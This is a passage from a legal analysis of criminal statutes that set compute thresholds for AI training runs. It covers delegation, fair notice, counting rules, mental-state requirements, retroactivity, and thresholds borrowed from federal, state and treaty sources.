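Pheasant's taillight charge was a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind of federal misdemeanor, while the hypothetical compute crime is a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years. Sauer and colleagues describe Pheasant's case as one about misdemeanor penalties, which could help a developer argue for a narrow reading of the decision. That argument has little support in the panel's language, which refers to "the criminal context" as a whole.

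The Supreme Court's cases do not draw a line at felonies either. The government won *Grimaud* and lost *Panama Refining*, though both involved maximum sentences of a year or less. The Toubys were convicted of felonies, Gundy faced up to ten years in prison, and Loving was sentenced to death, and all of them lost. Appeals courts have also upheld felony convictions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind Treasury's 10^25 investment threshold. In several cases they found that the Act constrained the President enough to satisfy a stricter test, if one applied. Those cases concerned foreign trade and sanctions, where courts accept broader delegations, so they support a limit on overseas investment better than a limit on domestic training.

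Severity could still matter to a judge who accepts the liberty argument, because if the threat of imprisonment creates the need for guidance, that need should grow with the length of the sentence. A felony conviction can also take away a person's right to vote or own a gun, which a misdemeanor usually does not. The land Act punishes only "knowing and willful" violations, while the invented compute law requires the defendant to know the relevant facts but not the law. A developer could thus face ten times the land Act's maximum sentence with less proof of fault. Neither the heavier penalty nor the weaker fault requirement has yet led a majority of the Supreme Court to require more guidance from Congress, but together they would give a judge better grounds for a stricter standard than the taillight offense did.

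### Where the dispute stands

Pheasant asked the Supreme Court to take his case in February 2026. The government waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in March. The Court's docket, *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), lists seven outside briefs, including one from Idaho and other states and one from federal public defenders. The libertarian Cato Institute also filed a brief supporting Pheasant, according to its *Pheasant v. United States*.

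In their May 2026 brief, Sauer and colleagues urged the Court not to hear the case. They argued that no other appeals court had disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, and that the case was not ready for review because Pheasant had not yet stood trial on the taillight charge. An acquittal would make his constitutional claim moot.

The justices were due to consider the petition at their conference of September 28, 2026. Neither the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for October 5 nor its *Order List* (2026) for October 13 announced that the Court would hear the case. A refusal would leave the panel's decision in force without endorsing its reasoning. The petitioner in *Keller v. United States* raises the same question and asks the Court, as an alternative, to hold that petition until it resolves Pheasant's.

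Unless the Supreme Court or the full Ninth Circuit overrules the panel, a trial judge in California, where many of the largest AI developers are based, would have to apply the ordinary test to a compute crime. A developer charged in a circuit that has not decided the question could still ask for a stricter standard, so whether the same federal threshold is valid could depend at first on where the government brought the case.

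## Fair notice when the number moves

Even if a court upholds the Agency's power to change the threshold, a developer could object that a particular change came without fair notice. The Due Process Clause requires that people be able to learn what is criminal before they act. The developer might argue that the rule was unclear, that the Agency failed to publish it, or that nobody at the company knew about it. Courts treat these as separate objections, and the fact that the threshold changes strengthens only some of them.

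### A definite limit with uncertain arithmetic

A published number is clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge, even when it changes. A limit of 5 × 10^25 operations is still definite if it was 10^26 a month earlier, just as a speed limit of 55 is still clear if it used to be 65.

The Supreme Court has accepted much looser rules. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), it upheld a regulation that required drivers carrying explosives or flammable liquids to avoid crowded streets and tunnels "so far as practicable". The statute punished only knowing violations. As the Court recalled in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), prosecutors had to prove that the company knew of a safer, practicable route and deliberately chose the tunnel, or willfully neglected to look for another way.

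The better vagueness objection is to how operations are counted. The invented statute forbids an unlicensed "training run of more than 10^26 operations" but doesn't define a training run or specify which operations belong to it. Two developers could do identical work and report totals on opposite sides of the threshold if only one counted the computation that produced its training data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that an uncertain definition makes some companies comply needlessly and leads others to break the law by accident. Under this statute, people at companies that broke the law by accident could go to prison.

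A court would probably not strike down the whole statute as vague. A defendant whose conduct a law clearly covers usually cannot argue that it is vague for someone else, so a developer who used 2 × 10^26 operations in pre-training alone would lose. The objection would help a developer whose total is over the limit if the disputed operations count and under it if they don't.

### What the European rules count

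The European Commission (2025) settled many of these disputes in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A criminal statute would need answers to the same questions. The Commission generally tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples instead of a complete list because training methods change too quickly.

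| Computation | Counts toward the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model's abilities or dangers | No |
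| Research and failed data experiments that contribute only lessons for the staff | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed the other 90 to find the best ones. But if a synthetic data experiment fails and the developer throws the results away, none of the compute used to generate them counts.

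Failed training runs are harder to classify. Large runs sometimes become unstable, and the developer then resumes training from a copy saved several days earlier. The abandoned work updated the model's parameters, which is a reason to count it, but none of those updates survive in the finished model. The Commission's examples do not cover this case. A company deciding whether to notify a regulator can include the abandoned work to be safe, but a criminal defendant would argue for leaving it out, and the rule of lenity would support that argument.

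The exclusion for repeated calculations can also determine whether a training run is lawful. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and piece of data, two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A developer short of memory can discard the intermediate results of the first step and calculate them again later, which raises the total to about eight. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations by the Commission's count would then use 5.3 × 10^25 on the chips. If the limit were 5 × 10^25 and the statute had no rule on repeated calculations, nobody could be sure whether the run was lawful.

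The European Commission's treatment of fine-tuning depends on who does it. When the original developer fine-tunes a model, the Commission treats the work as part of the same model and adds the compute to the total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ also explains that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Nonbinding guidelines may be enough for a regulator that intends to work with companies. For a criminal law, Congress should put the counting rules in the statute or have the Agency issue them as a binding regulation, so that a developer who follows them has a defense.

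### Errors in the estimate

Even with perfect counting rules, a developer may get the total wrong. The Commission accepts estimates based on the model's design or on the hardware. The hardware formula is:

> operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50 percent of that. At that rate, about 7,800 chips perform 10^25 operations in a 30-day month and 6 × 10^25 in six months. If the chips ran at 40 percent, the six-month total would be 4.8 × 10^25. A wrong assumption about utilization could therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about whether the run exceeded a limit of 5 × 10^25.

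The Commission asks for estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. It allows this much error partly because developers must estimate the total before the main run starts. An estimate of 4.5 × 10^25 could therefore mean an actual total between about 3.2 × 10^25 and 5.9 × 10^25. To be confident of staying under 5 × 10^25, a developer with that margin of error would have to plan for no more than 3.8 × 10^25.

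The 30 percent tolerance sets how accurate a report must be and does not raise the EU's threshold. A criminal court would ask how much compute the developer actually used, and logs kept during the run should give a more precise figure than a forecast. If the logs were missing and an outside expert's estimate could be wrong by 30 percent either way, the estimate would have to exceed about 7.1 × 10^25 for its whole range to lie above 5 × 10^25. Prosecutors need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so a developer would have a strong defense if the estimate were lower than that.

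*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and to verify runs that developers have not declared, and it calls for standardized methods. Congress could require developers above some lower threshold to keep logs in a standard form, which would help prosecutors and protect developers who had stayed under the limit.

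### Publication as legal notice

Federal law generally presumes that people know a rule once the government has published it. Under section 1507 of Title 44, reproduced in the National Archives' *Federal Register Act*, an agency gives legal notice by filing a rule with the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's daily journal of rules. A copy must also be available for public inspection. Until both happen, the rule is not valid against anyone who doesn't actually know of it.

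Legal notice of a federal document can come before the document appears in print. President Trump signed an executive order on regulatory crimes on May 9, 2025. The order reached the Office of the Federal Register at 8:45 a.m. on May 13 and appeared in print on May 14. Notice of a revised threshold could also come before print, although a rule takes effect only on the date it specifies.

The presumption can be harsh. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal agency's local representatives told Idaho farmers that their wheat crop was insurable, but the published regulations excluded it. After the crop failed, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the regulations bound the farmers whether or not they had read them. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that every farmer knows what the Federal Register contains. *Merrill* concerned only an insurance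 payment, but the Court later applied the same principle to criminal regulations in *International Minerals*.

Section 1507 makes an exception where notice by publication is "insufficient in law". The main constitutional example is *Lambert v. California* (1957). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering. The Supreme Court reversed a woman's conviction because she had done nothing except be in the city and had no reason to know of the duty. Training a large model takes months of planning and a lot of money, so *Lambert* would not help a developer who failed to look up the limit.

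The indexed statute's publication clause is too loose. It requires the Agency to publish the efficiency gain *G* but does not specify where, so officials might think a page on the Agency's website is enough. It also leaves each developer to divide 10^26 by *G*. The Agency should publish the resulting number of operations in the Federal Register to prevent disputes about rounding.

### What the defendant must know

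Proper publication makes the new threshold binding, but to convict a developer, prosecutors must also prove the mental element, because the invented statute applies only to someone who "knowingly" carries out an unlicensed run above the threshold. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court quoted a treatise on the ambiguity of such sentences. If a law punishes anyone who "knowingly sells a security without a permit", grammar alone does not determine whether the seller must know that there was no permit or only that there was a sale.

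*International Minerals* supports reading "knowingly" to require knowledge of the facts but not of the regulation. The company shipped sulfuric acid and another acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation". Justice William O. Douglas, writing for six justices, treated those words as shorthand for knowingly doing what the regulations forbid. A shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would be innocent, but one who knew it was acid and had never heard of the regulation would be guilty. Douglas reasoned that anyone who handles dangerous materials must expect regulation. He suggested that a law about pencils or dental floss might raise serious due process questions if it punished people without proof of a guilty mind on every part of the offense.

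In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart read the statute literally, since a person who doesn't know of a regulation can hardly violate it knowingly. He thought the decision would make little difference to regular shippers, because juries would readily infer that they knew the rules. The risk fell on people who shipped a dangerous product once in their lives and relied on the carrier to label it.

At the median H100 rental price in August 2026, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $117 million, and a company spending that much can be expected to check the law. But a run of 10^24 operations, the indexed statute's floor, costs only about $2.3 million, which a university laboratory or a new company could afford. Stewart's objection therefore becomes more persuasive as the threshold falls.

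The Court extended "knowingly" further in *Liparota*. Frank Liparota, who co-owned a Chicago sandwich shop, bought food stamps from an undercover agent at a discount. The law punished anyone who knowingly acquired them "in any manner not authorized by" the statute or regulations, and the Court held that to be guilty, he had to know his purchases were unauthorized. A narrower reading of "knowingly" would have made it a crime for a food stamp recipient to unknowingly shop at a store that charged more than its normal prices.

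Justice William Brennan denied that this excused ignorance of the law. He compared the offense to receiving stolen goods, where the defendant must know that the goods are stolen but not that receiving them is a crime. Similarly, a developer might have to know that a run exceeded the current threshold, but not that exceeding it was a felony.

Drug cases show how the two approaches can overlap. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government prosecuted a man under the Analogue Act for selling "bath salts", which are synthetic stimulants. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains that prosecutors can prove knowledge of a controlled substance in two ways. They can show that defendants knew they had some controlled drug, even without knowing which one, or, in most cases, that they knew what the drug was.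 A dealer who knows a package contains heroin therefore has no defense in not knowing that heroin is illegal. By the same logic, prosecutors would only need to show that a developer knew a run had used 6 × 10^25 operations. Chief Justice Roberts wrote separately to question whether knowing a drug's identity should be enough for someone who did not know the law controlled it.

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) involved a crime with an exception for authorized conduct, which a compute licensing law would also have. Two doctors faced charges of prescribing opioids outside the limits of a regulation that allows prescriptions for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice. The Supreme Court held that once a doctor offers evidence of authorization, the government must prove that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without it. Justice Stephen Breyer relied partly on the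 heavy penalties and the regulation's vague wording. The decision would help a developer who sincerely thought its license covered a training run, but would give less help to one who merely missed a change in a precise number.

The table applies two possible mental elements to a developer without a license when the limit is 5 × 10^25.

| Developer's mistake | Must know how much compute the run used | Must also know that the total exceeds the current threshold |
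|---|---|---|
| Believes the run used 4 × 10^25 operations when it used 5.5 × 10^25 | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knows the run used 6 × 10^25 but thinks the limit is still 10^26 | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Knows how much compute went into synthetic data but thinks the law leaves it out | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Knows the total and the limit but wrongly thinks the rule is invalid | Guilty | Guilty |

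Under the present wording, a court might follow *International Minerals* because the Agency would regulate large runs as dangerous, or *Liparota* because training software is ordinarily innocent. *International Minerals* seems slightly closer for a threshold near today's largest runs. For a felony with a ten-year maximum, Congress should settle the question by requiring proof that the defendant knew the run exceeded the threshold then in force. Otherwise, an engineer could comply with the law in June and commit a felony in July without knowing that the threshold had changed.

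This requirement would add little to prosecutors' burden. Under *Liparota*, they don't have to prove that the defendant knew of a specific regulation, and they can use circumstances to prove knowledge, such as Liparota's purchases at a discount in a back room. The Eighth Circuit relied on that part of the opinion in a later food stamp case to uphold a judge's refusal to give the defendant's proposed jury instruction. The Agency could also send each new threshold directly to developers and cloud companies and keep proof of delivery. Someone who suspected that the limit had fallen and deliberately avoided checking would count as knowing under the doctrine of willful blindness. Someone who was merely careless would not face prison, but Congress could impose a civil fine.

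### The 2025 order on regulatory crimes

Current executive policy favors a similar approach. *Executive Order 14294* (2025) discourages criminal enforcement of regulations and tells prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. President Trump noted in the order that the Code of Federal Regulations is more than 175,000 pages long and that nobody knows how many crimes it contains.

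Agencies must list the regulatory crimes they enforce, with the penalties and mental elements, and update the list at least once a year. The order strongly discourages prosecution for any offense missing from the list. Agencies should label new rules that carry criminal penalties as criminal and specify a mental element for each part of the offense. For a compute threshold, the Agency would have to specify one for the size of the run, one for the current limit and one for the lack of a license.

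A developer could not rely on the order in court, because it creates no enforceable rights and a later President could revoke it. It also exempts laws and regulations related to national security or defense, and the government could easily place a rule about mass-casualty weapons in that category. Even where the order applies, it might not favor a large AI company, because agencies should consider the risk of harm, the defendant's potential gain and whether the defendant had specialized knowledge of the industry before referring a case for prosecution. The drafting advice would be more useful in the compute statute itself, where it would bind the Agency and prosecutors.

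### A training run that straddles the change

Article I also forbids ex post facto laws, which punish an act that was lawful when someone did it or increase the punishment afterwards. Courts would very likely apply this ban to a new threshold, because Congress cannot avoid a constitutional limit by having an agency act for it. Separately, the Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly allows it, and none of the three invented statutes does.

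Suppose a developer without a license starts a run on January 1 that uses 10^25 operations a month. The developer plans to finish at the end of August with a total of 8 × 10^25, which is under the limit of 10^26. On July 1, when the run has used 6 × 10^25 operations, a new rule lowers the limit to 5 × 10^25.

The work before July 1 remains lawful, even though the run passed 5 × 10^25 operations at the end of May. The government cannot prosecute anyone for June's training, so if the developer stops on June 30, it has committed no crime.

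Continuing in July is riskier. The statute forbids carrying out a run above the threshold, and the most natural reading counts the whole run, including the first six months. On that reading, even one more hour of training would be a felony. The developer would object that most of the compute was lawful when used, but the objection would probably fail because the forbidden act would be the training in July, which the developer could avoid by stopping. Courts have similarly allowed the government to punish people for having guns after a new law forbade it, even when their disqualifying convictions came before the law.

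The developer would have a better argument about what the statute means. Courts presume that a new law does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly intended it to. A judge could therefore count only operations performed from July 1 (2 × 10^25 in this case) or apply the lower limit only to runs that start after that date. But counting only the later operations creates a loophole, because a developer that had used 9 × 10^25 by July could add another 4 × 10^25 and finish with 1.3 × 10^26, above both the old and new limits. The rule should specify which operations count and keep the old limit in force for runs under way.

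A prosecutor who charged the whole run would also need to keep the jury from convicting based only on training before July 1. In *United States v. Marcus* (2010), the defendant's conduct began before the relevant criminal statute existed and continued afterwards. The Supreme Court reasoned that a jury instruction could prevent a conviction based only on the earlier conduct. In the compute case, the judge should tell jurors that to convict, they must find unlawful training on or after July 1.

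### Keeping and using the model

If the developer stops on June 30, it still has a partly trained model whose training used 6 × 10^25 operations. The hypothetical statute punishes training, so the developer may keep the model and sell access to it. Answering customers' questions doesn't add to the training total.

If the law counts fine-tuning by the original developer as part of the same run, as the Commission's approach would, even a small update after July 1 belongs to a run that already exceeds the limit. A developer that used 10^23 operations to fix a security flaw could commit the same felony as one that continued its original training plan. Congress could avoid this absurd result by exempting later work up to a small share of the original compute, perhaps 1 percent, or any work the Agency approves as a safety repair.

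Congress could go further and ban the possession or use of unlicensed models above the new threshold, which the Ex Post Facto Clause would probably also permit. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia ban on possessing liquor as applied to bottles the owner had bought lawfully before the ban, because the crime was keeping them afterwards. A 2018 Justice Department rule similarly treated bump stocks, which let a rifle fire rapidly, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) because the statute's definition of a machine gun did not cover bump stocks.

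A possession ban would need more than publication in the Federal Register. Copies of a model might be on the computers of researchers and small companies that had no part in training it and do not know how much compute it used. Someone who leaves an old file on a disk is closer to the woman in *Lambert* than to a developer carrying out a training run. Such a ban should cover only people who know that the model exceeds the limit, and give them a reasonable time to delete it or apply for a license.

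### Protecting runs under way

Delaying the effective date is the simplest remedy, but a short delay would not help the developer in the example. If the Agency published the new threshold on June 1 and made it effective 30 days later, the run would have reached 5 × 10^25 operations before the developer could respond. A 180-day delay, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would postpone the rule until November 28, nearly three months after the run ends. It would also give every other developer almost six months to start and finish new runs under the old limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, it would fall by nearly 40 percent during the delay.

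Exempting training runs already under way would target the problem more precisely. The new limit could take effect quickly for new projects, while the example run continued to 8 × 10^25. However, developers might start small runs just before each update to qualify for the exemption, then enlarge them later. To prevent this, the Agency could require proof that substantial training had begun before it proposed the rule, hold the developer to the size in its existing plans, and set a final completion date. For a limit meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, Congress might also let the Agency deny the exemption to a particular run if it found, after a hearing, that finishing the run would create a serious risk.

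The EU used a gentler transition when its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission asked companies that were training or planning new models to explain how and when they would comply, and could not fine them until August 2026. The duties still applied to new models from the first day, so these companies depended on the regulator's patience. That would be unsafe in criminal law, because a change of prosecutor could end that patience. An exemption must be written into the rule so that a court can enforce it.

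Advance rulings would help with disputes over how to count compute. A developer would describe a planned run, and the Agency would answer within a fixed time whether it needed a license. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, has a similar procedure under which the Attorney General must answer a company's question about planned conduct within 30 days, and a favorable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful. After *Merrill*, developers would be unwise to trust informal advice from an official, so Congress should make these rulings binding on prosecutors unless the developer left out important facts. A ruling should also remain valid for the whole run even if the threshold changes. Even with these protections, the procedure could delay projects and would require companies to reveal their plans to the government.

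A safety margin protects developers against honest errors in measurement. With the limit at 5 × 10^25, Congress could reserve prison for runs above 6.5 × 10^25, 30 percent above the limit, and impose civil fines between the two figures. Some developers would deliberately train in that range and accept the fine unless it was large enough to discourage them. The margin would do little for a developer caught by a change in the law. At 10^25 operations a month, the example run would pass 6.5 × 10^25 in mid-July.

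## Thresholds borrowed from another government or an international body

A legislature can avoid measuring algorithmic efficiency by borrowing a compute threshold from another government or an international body. A state might punish unlicensed training above the federal threshold, or Congress might enforce a limit set under a treaty. The wording of the law determines whether the legislature has adopted only the threshold in force at enactment or also any later revisions.

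Suppose a state makes it a felony to train a model without a license using more operations than "the federal threshold in force on January 1, 2027", which is 10^26 on that day. The legislators know what threshold they are voting for, and it stays at 10^26 for the state crime whatever federal officials do later. If the statute instead says "the federal threshold as revised from time to time" and a federal agency lowers the figure to 5 × 10^25 in 2028, an unlicensed run of 6 × 10^25 operations becomes a state felony even though nobody in the state government has acted. Lawyers call the first approach static incorporation and the second dynamic incorporation.

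If a state statute copies another body's current threshold, the number goes out of date like any other fixed threshold. Automatically adopting that body's later changes keeps the number current, but it lets officials whom the state cannot instruct or remove define a state crime. State constitutions govern how state legislatures may delegate, so the federal tests in *Gundy* and *Consumers' Research* do not settle whether a state may do this.

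### State drug laws that follow the federal lists

Most of the useful cases are about drugs, because many states wanted their drug lists to match the federal ones. In a 1970 case about LSD, which the state's statute did not name, the South Dakota Supreme Court stated a common rule that a legislature may adopt existing federal regulations but generally not future ones. In *State v. Welch*, the Florida Supreme Court described its 1972 decision about the drug STP, which held Florida's drug law unconstitutional to the extent that it adopted future acts of Congress.

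The Washington Supreme Court explained the objections most fully in *State v. Dougall* (1977). Under Washington's statute, a drug that federal officials listed as controlled became controlled in the state 30 days after the listing appeared in the Federal Register, unless the state pharmacy board objected. Federal officials listed Valium, a common sedative, in June 1975, and the board did nothing. It told the state's prosecutors about the change in April 1976. Two months later, the state charged Mike Dougall with possessing Valium.

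The court ordered the charge dismissed for two reasons. First, it held that the statute gave no fair notice, because the only way to learn which drugs were illegal was to search the Federal Register, which even many lawyers could not easily get. The prosecutor admitted at oral argument that without an up-to-date search he could not rule out that aspirin was illegal. Second, the court held that the legislature had unlawfully delegated its power by adopting federal rules that did not yet exist. It relied on an 1896 Ohio case in which the court refused to let the editors of a reference book define a crime. The defendant in that case had sold a drug that met the book's standards when the legislature adopted them, but not the standards in a later edition.

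Ohio's judges were more accepting a century later. In *State v. Klinck* (1989), a case about the painkiller pentazocine, the Ohio Supreme Court voted four to three to uphold a statute that automatically added any drug newly listed by the federal government to the state's list. The majority agreed that a state legislature ordinarily cannot delegate to a federal agency, because the state has no control over it. But Ohio's pharmacy board could move a drug to a different schedule after the federal decision, and the majority thought this gave the state enough control.

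The dissenters pointed out that the board could make the controls stricter but could not put a drug on a lower schedule than federal officials had chosen, so those officials decided the minimum that Ohio would punish. This is a strong objection. Washington's board had more control than Ohio's because it could stop a federal listing from taking effect automatically, yet Washington's statute failed and Ohio's survived. The two decisions seem to reflect a disagreement about delegation more than a difference between the statutes.

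### A state AI crime tied to a federal number

In a state that follows *Dougall*, a prosecutor could not rely on a later federal reduction of the threshold. The Washington Supreme Court struck down the state's statute only to the extent that it adopted future federal changes, so the threshold in force when a state enacted its law would probably survive. An unlicensed run of 6 × 10^25 operations might then violate federal law but not state law.

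The same reasoning applies when the federal threshold rises, because *Dougall* also covers the automatic removal of drugs from the list. If federal officials raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, a court might find that the state crime still began at 10^26. A developer who relied on the statute's wording when training with 5 × 10^26 operations would have a good due process defense, but a careful legislature would settle the question in the statute.

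The notice objection has weakened since 1977, because anyone can now read the Federal Register online. The delegation objection is as strong as before, because it concerns who makes the decision. A state could answer it as Ohio did, by letting a state body revise the threshold. Letting that body raise the threshold as well as lower it would be safer, and would also satisfy the main concern of the *Klinck* dissenters.

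A state can also have its own agency adopt each federal change. Missouri law requires the Department of Health and Senior Services to control drugs as federal law does and to submit emergency rules for this purpose. Under a similar AI law, a developer could find the current threshold in the state's own rules. But if the agency must copy every federal change, federal officials still in effect set the threshold, and a court that agreed with *Dougall* might object to the delegation.

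A borrowed threshold may also have been chosen for a different purpose. A federal official might readily lower a reporting threshold if the only result were more paperwork. If a state had tied a felony to that threshold, lowering it would expose more developers to prison, though the official may never have considered whether they deserved it. The state would also need to adopt the federal rules for counting compute, so that both governments reach the same total for the same training run.

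### How UN decisions reach American drug law

The Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a 1971 treaty covering drugs such as LSD and amphetamine, has its own schedules. A country or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change. The WHO assesses the drug, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes. A change needs two-thirds of the Commission's 53 member states. It takes full effect for each treaty party 180 days after the UN sends notice of it. Within that period, a country that objects to a new listing can notify the UN that it will apply only certain minimum controls. It can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

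The vote does not change American law by itself. According to the U.S. Code's *Congressional Findings and Declarations*, the convention does not operate on its own, so Congress passed legislation to carry it out. Section 811(d) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. Before the vote, HHS publishes the proposal, takes public comments and recommends a position. Its recommendation binds the American representative.
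2. After the vote, HHS decides whether existing American controls already satisfy the treaty.
3. If they don't and HHS agrees with the UN decision, it recommends that the Attorney General begin the ordinary scheduling procedure. If HHS disagrees, it can have the Secretary of State notify the UN that the United States accepts only the minimum controls.
4. If the ordinary procedure will not finish in time, or the United States has given that notice, the Attorney General must put the drug in Schedule IV or V, whichever better fits the minimum treaty duty.

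In the last step, the Attorney General must take comments on the order but does not have to make the usual findings about the drug. Illegally selling a Schedule IV drug can bring up to five years in prison. A UN vote can therefore lead to a new federal crime even when HHS thinks the drug needs no further control. The defendant still violates an order that an American official issued under an American statute, so people can read a domestic rule and sue the official who issued it.

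If a treaty already in force on October 27, 1970 requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General "shall" issue an order controlling it, without HHS's evaluation, a hearing or the ordinary findings. Todd Blanche used this power for the April 2026 marijuana order. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), a law review article, argues that the provision is an unconstitutional delegation to international bodies. The government can reply that the Attorney General chooses the schedule, but he cannot leave the drug off the lists if the treaty requires control. His order therefore gives the public notice of the crime without showing that an American official decided it was needed.

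### Later decisions under a treaty

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered what happens when no domestic order adopts a later international decision. The case arose under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty banned new production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that its parties agreed to permit. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for such uses, including up to 7,659 tons of new production. They also said each country should take its existing stocks into account.

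The EPA authorized the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions required the EPA to use more of the stockpile first. The Clean Air Act let the EPA grant only exemptions consistent with the Protocol, and the group argued that this made the parties' decisions binding too.

The court disagreed. Judge Randolph wrote that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty changes without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He avoided that constitutional problem by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation. If the members of a fuel-conservation treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he reasoned, nobody would think the speed limit on American roads had changed.

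The decision is narrower than this example suggests, because the court interpreted one statute and did not hold that Congress could never adopt future international decisions. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited." The Clean Air Act also defines the Protocol to include later "adjustments", which are formal changes that the parties can make without a new ratification. Both sides agreed that the 2004 decision was not an adjustment, so the court did not have to decide whether Congress could give adjustments legal force in advance.

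Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow the Protocol's phaseout schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter. A later international vote to speed up the phaseout would not have changed the EPA's instructions, even though the Act's general definition incorporates future changes.

### An international body that could lower a compute limit

Under some proposed AI treaties, governments would revise the threshold at meetings like those held under the Montreal Protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes a draft by Miotti and Wasil in which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

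The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a faster process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

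A technical body would administer these limits under an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Under Article III, the head of the technical body, the Director-General, would normally propose changes to technical definitions. But the Director-General could change a compute threshold immediately if the change was time-sensitive and "inaction poses a security risk." The new threshold would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it by consensus, so either country could block an extension. Another clause would let each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could perhaps cancel a change before the 30 days were over.

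The draft requires each country to prohibit training above the limits but leaves the penalties to national law. Suppose the United States joins, Congress makes it a felony to exceed the treaty limit, and the Director-General later lowers that limit from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23. If the statute does not mention later changes, the reasoning in the D.C. Circuit case suggests that an American court would keep applying the old limit. A developer could still be prosecuted for a run of 2 × 10^24, but not for one of 8 × 10^23.

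If Congress expressly adopted every change the Director-General makes, a court could not avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. The run of 8 × 10^23 would be lawful in February, a felony in March and lawful again in April if the Council did not approve the change. The government would stress that the United States had agreed to the process and could veto a lasting reduction. A defendant would answer that the rule could apply for up to 30 days without any American official's approval. The defendant could also cite *Touby*, where the government's own lawyer thought only an officer of the United States could schedule a drug. The Director-General would be an international official whom the American and Chinese governments appoint jointly. The defendant seems to have the better argument, especially since the statute would carry a prison sentence.

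Congress could follow section 811(d) and make the new limit enforceable only after an American agency adopts it by order. That would solve much of the legal problem, but ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking takes far longer than 30 days, so the international change might lapse before the domestic one took effect. If the agency could refuse, the United States might also break its promise to the other countries.

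The approval system that Scher and colleagues propose could avoid this conflict. A run above 10^22 operations could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Congress could pass a statute making it a crime to train above 10^22 operations without that approval. If the Director-General lowered the upper limit to 5 × 10^23, the American inspector could refuse to approve larger runs, and the definition of the crime would not change. Runs already under way would need a different remedy, such as an order to pause, which the technical body could issue if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. Domestic law would have to make that order binding on the developer.

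A fixed limit of 10^22 operations would affect small developers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in about a week. A university group could own that much hardware, so the duty to get approval would need wide publicity.

### Parliamentary approval in Britain

Britain can add a drug to its list of controlled drugs, or remove one, through an Order in Council, a formal order that ministers prepare under section 2 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*. Ministers must first consult an expert advisory council or act on its recommendation, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the order. Members normally vote on the whole order and cannot amend it, which makes the procedure quicker than passing an act.

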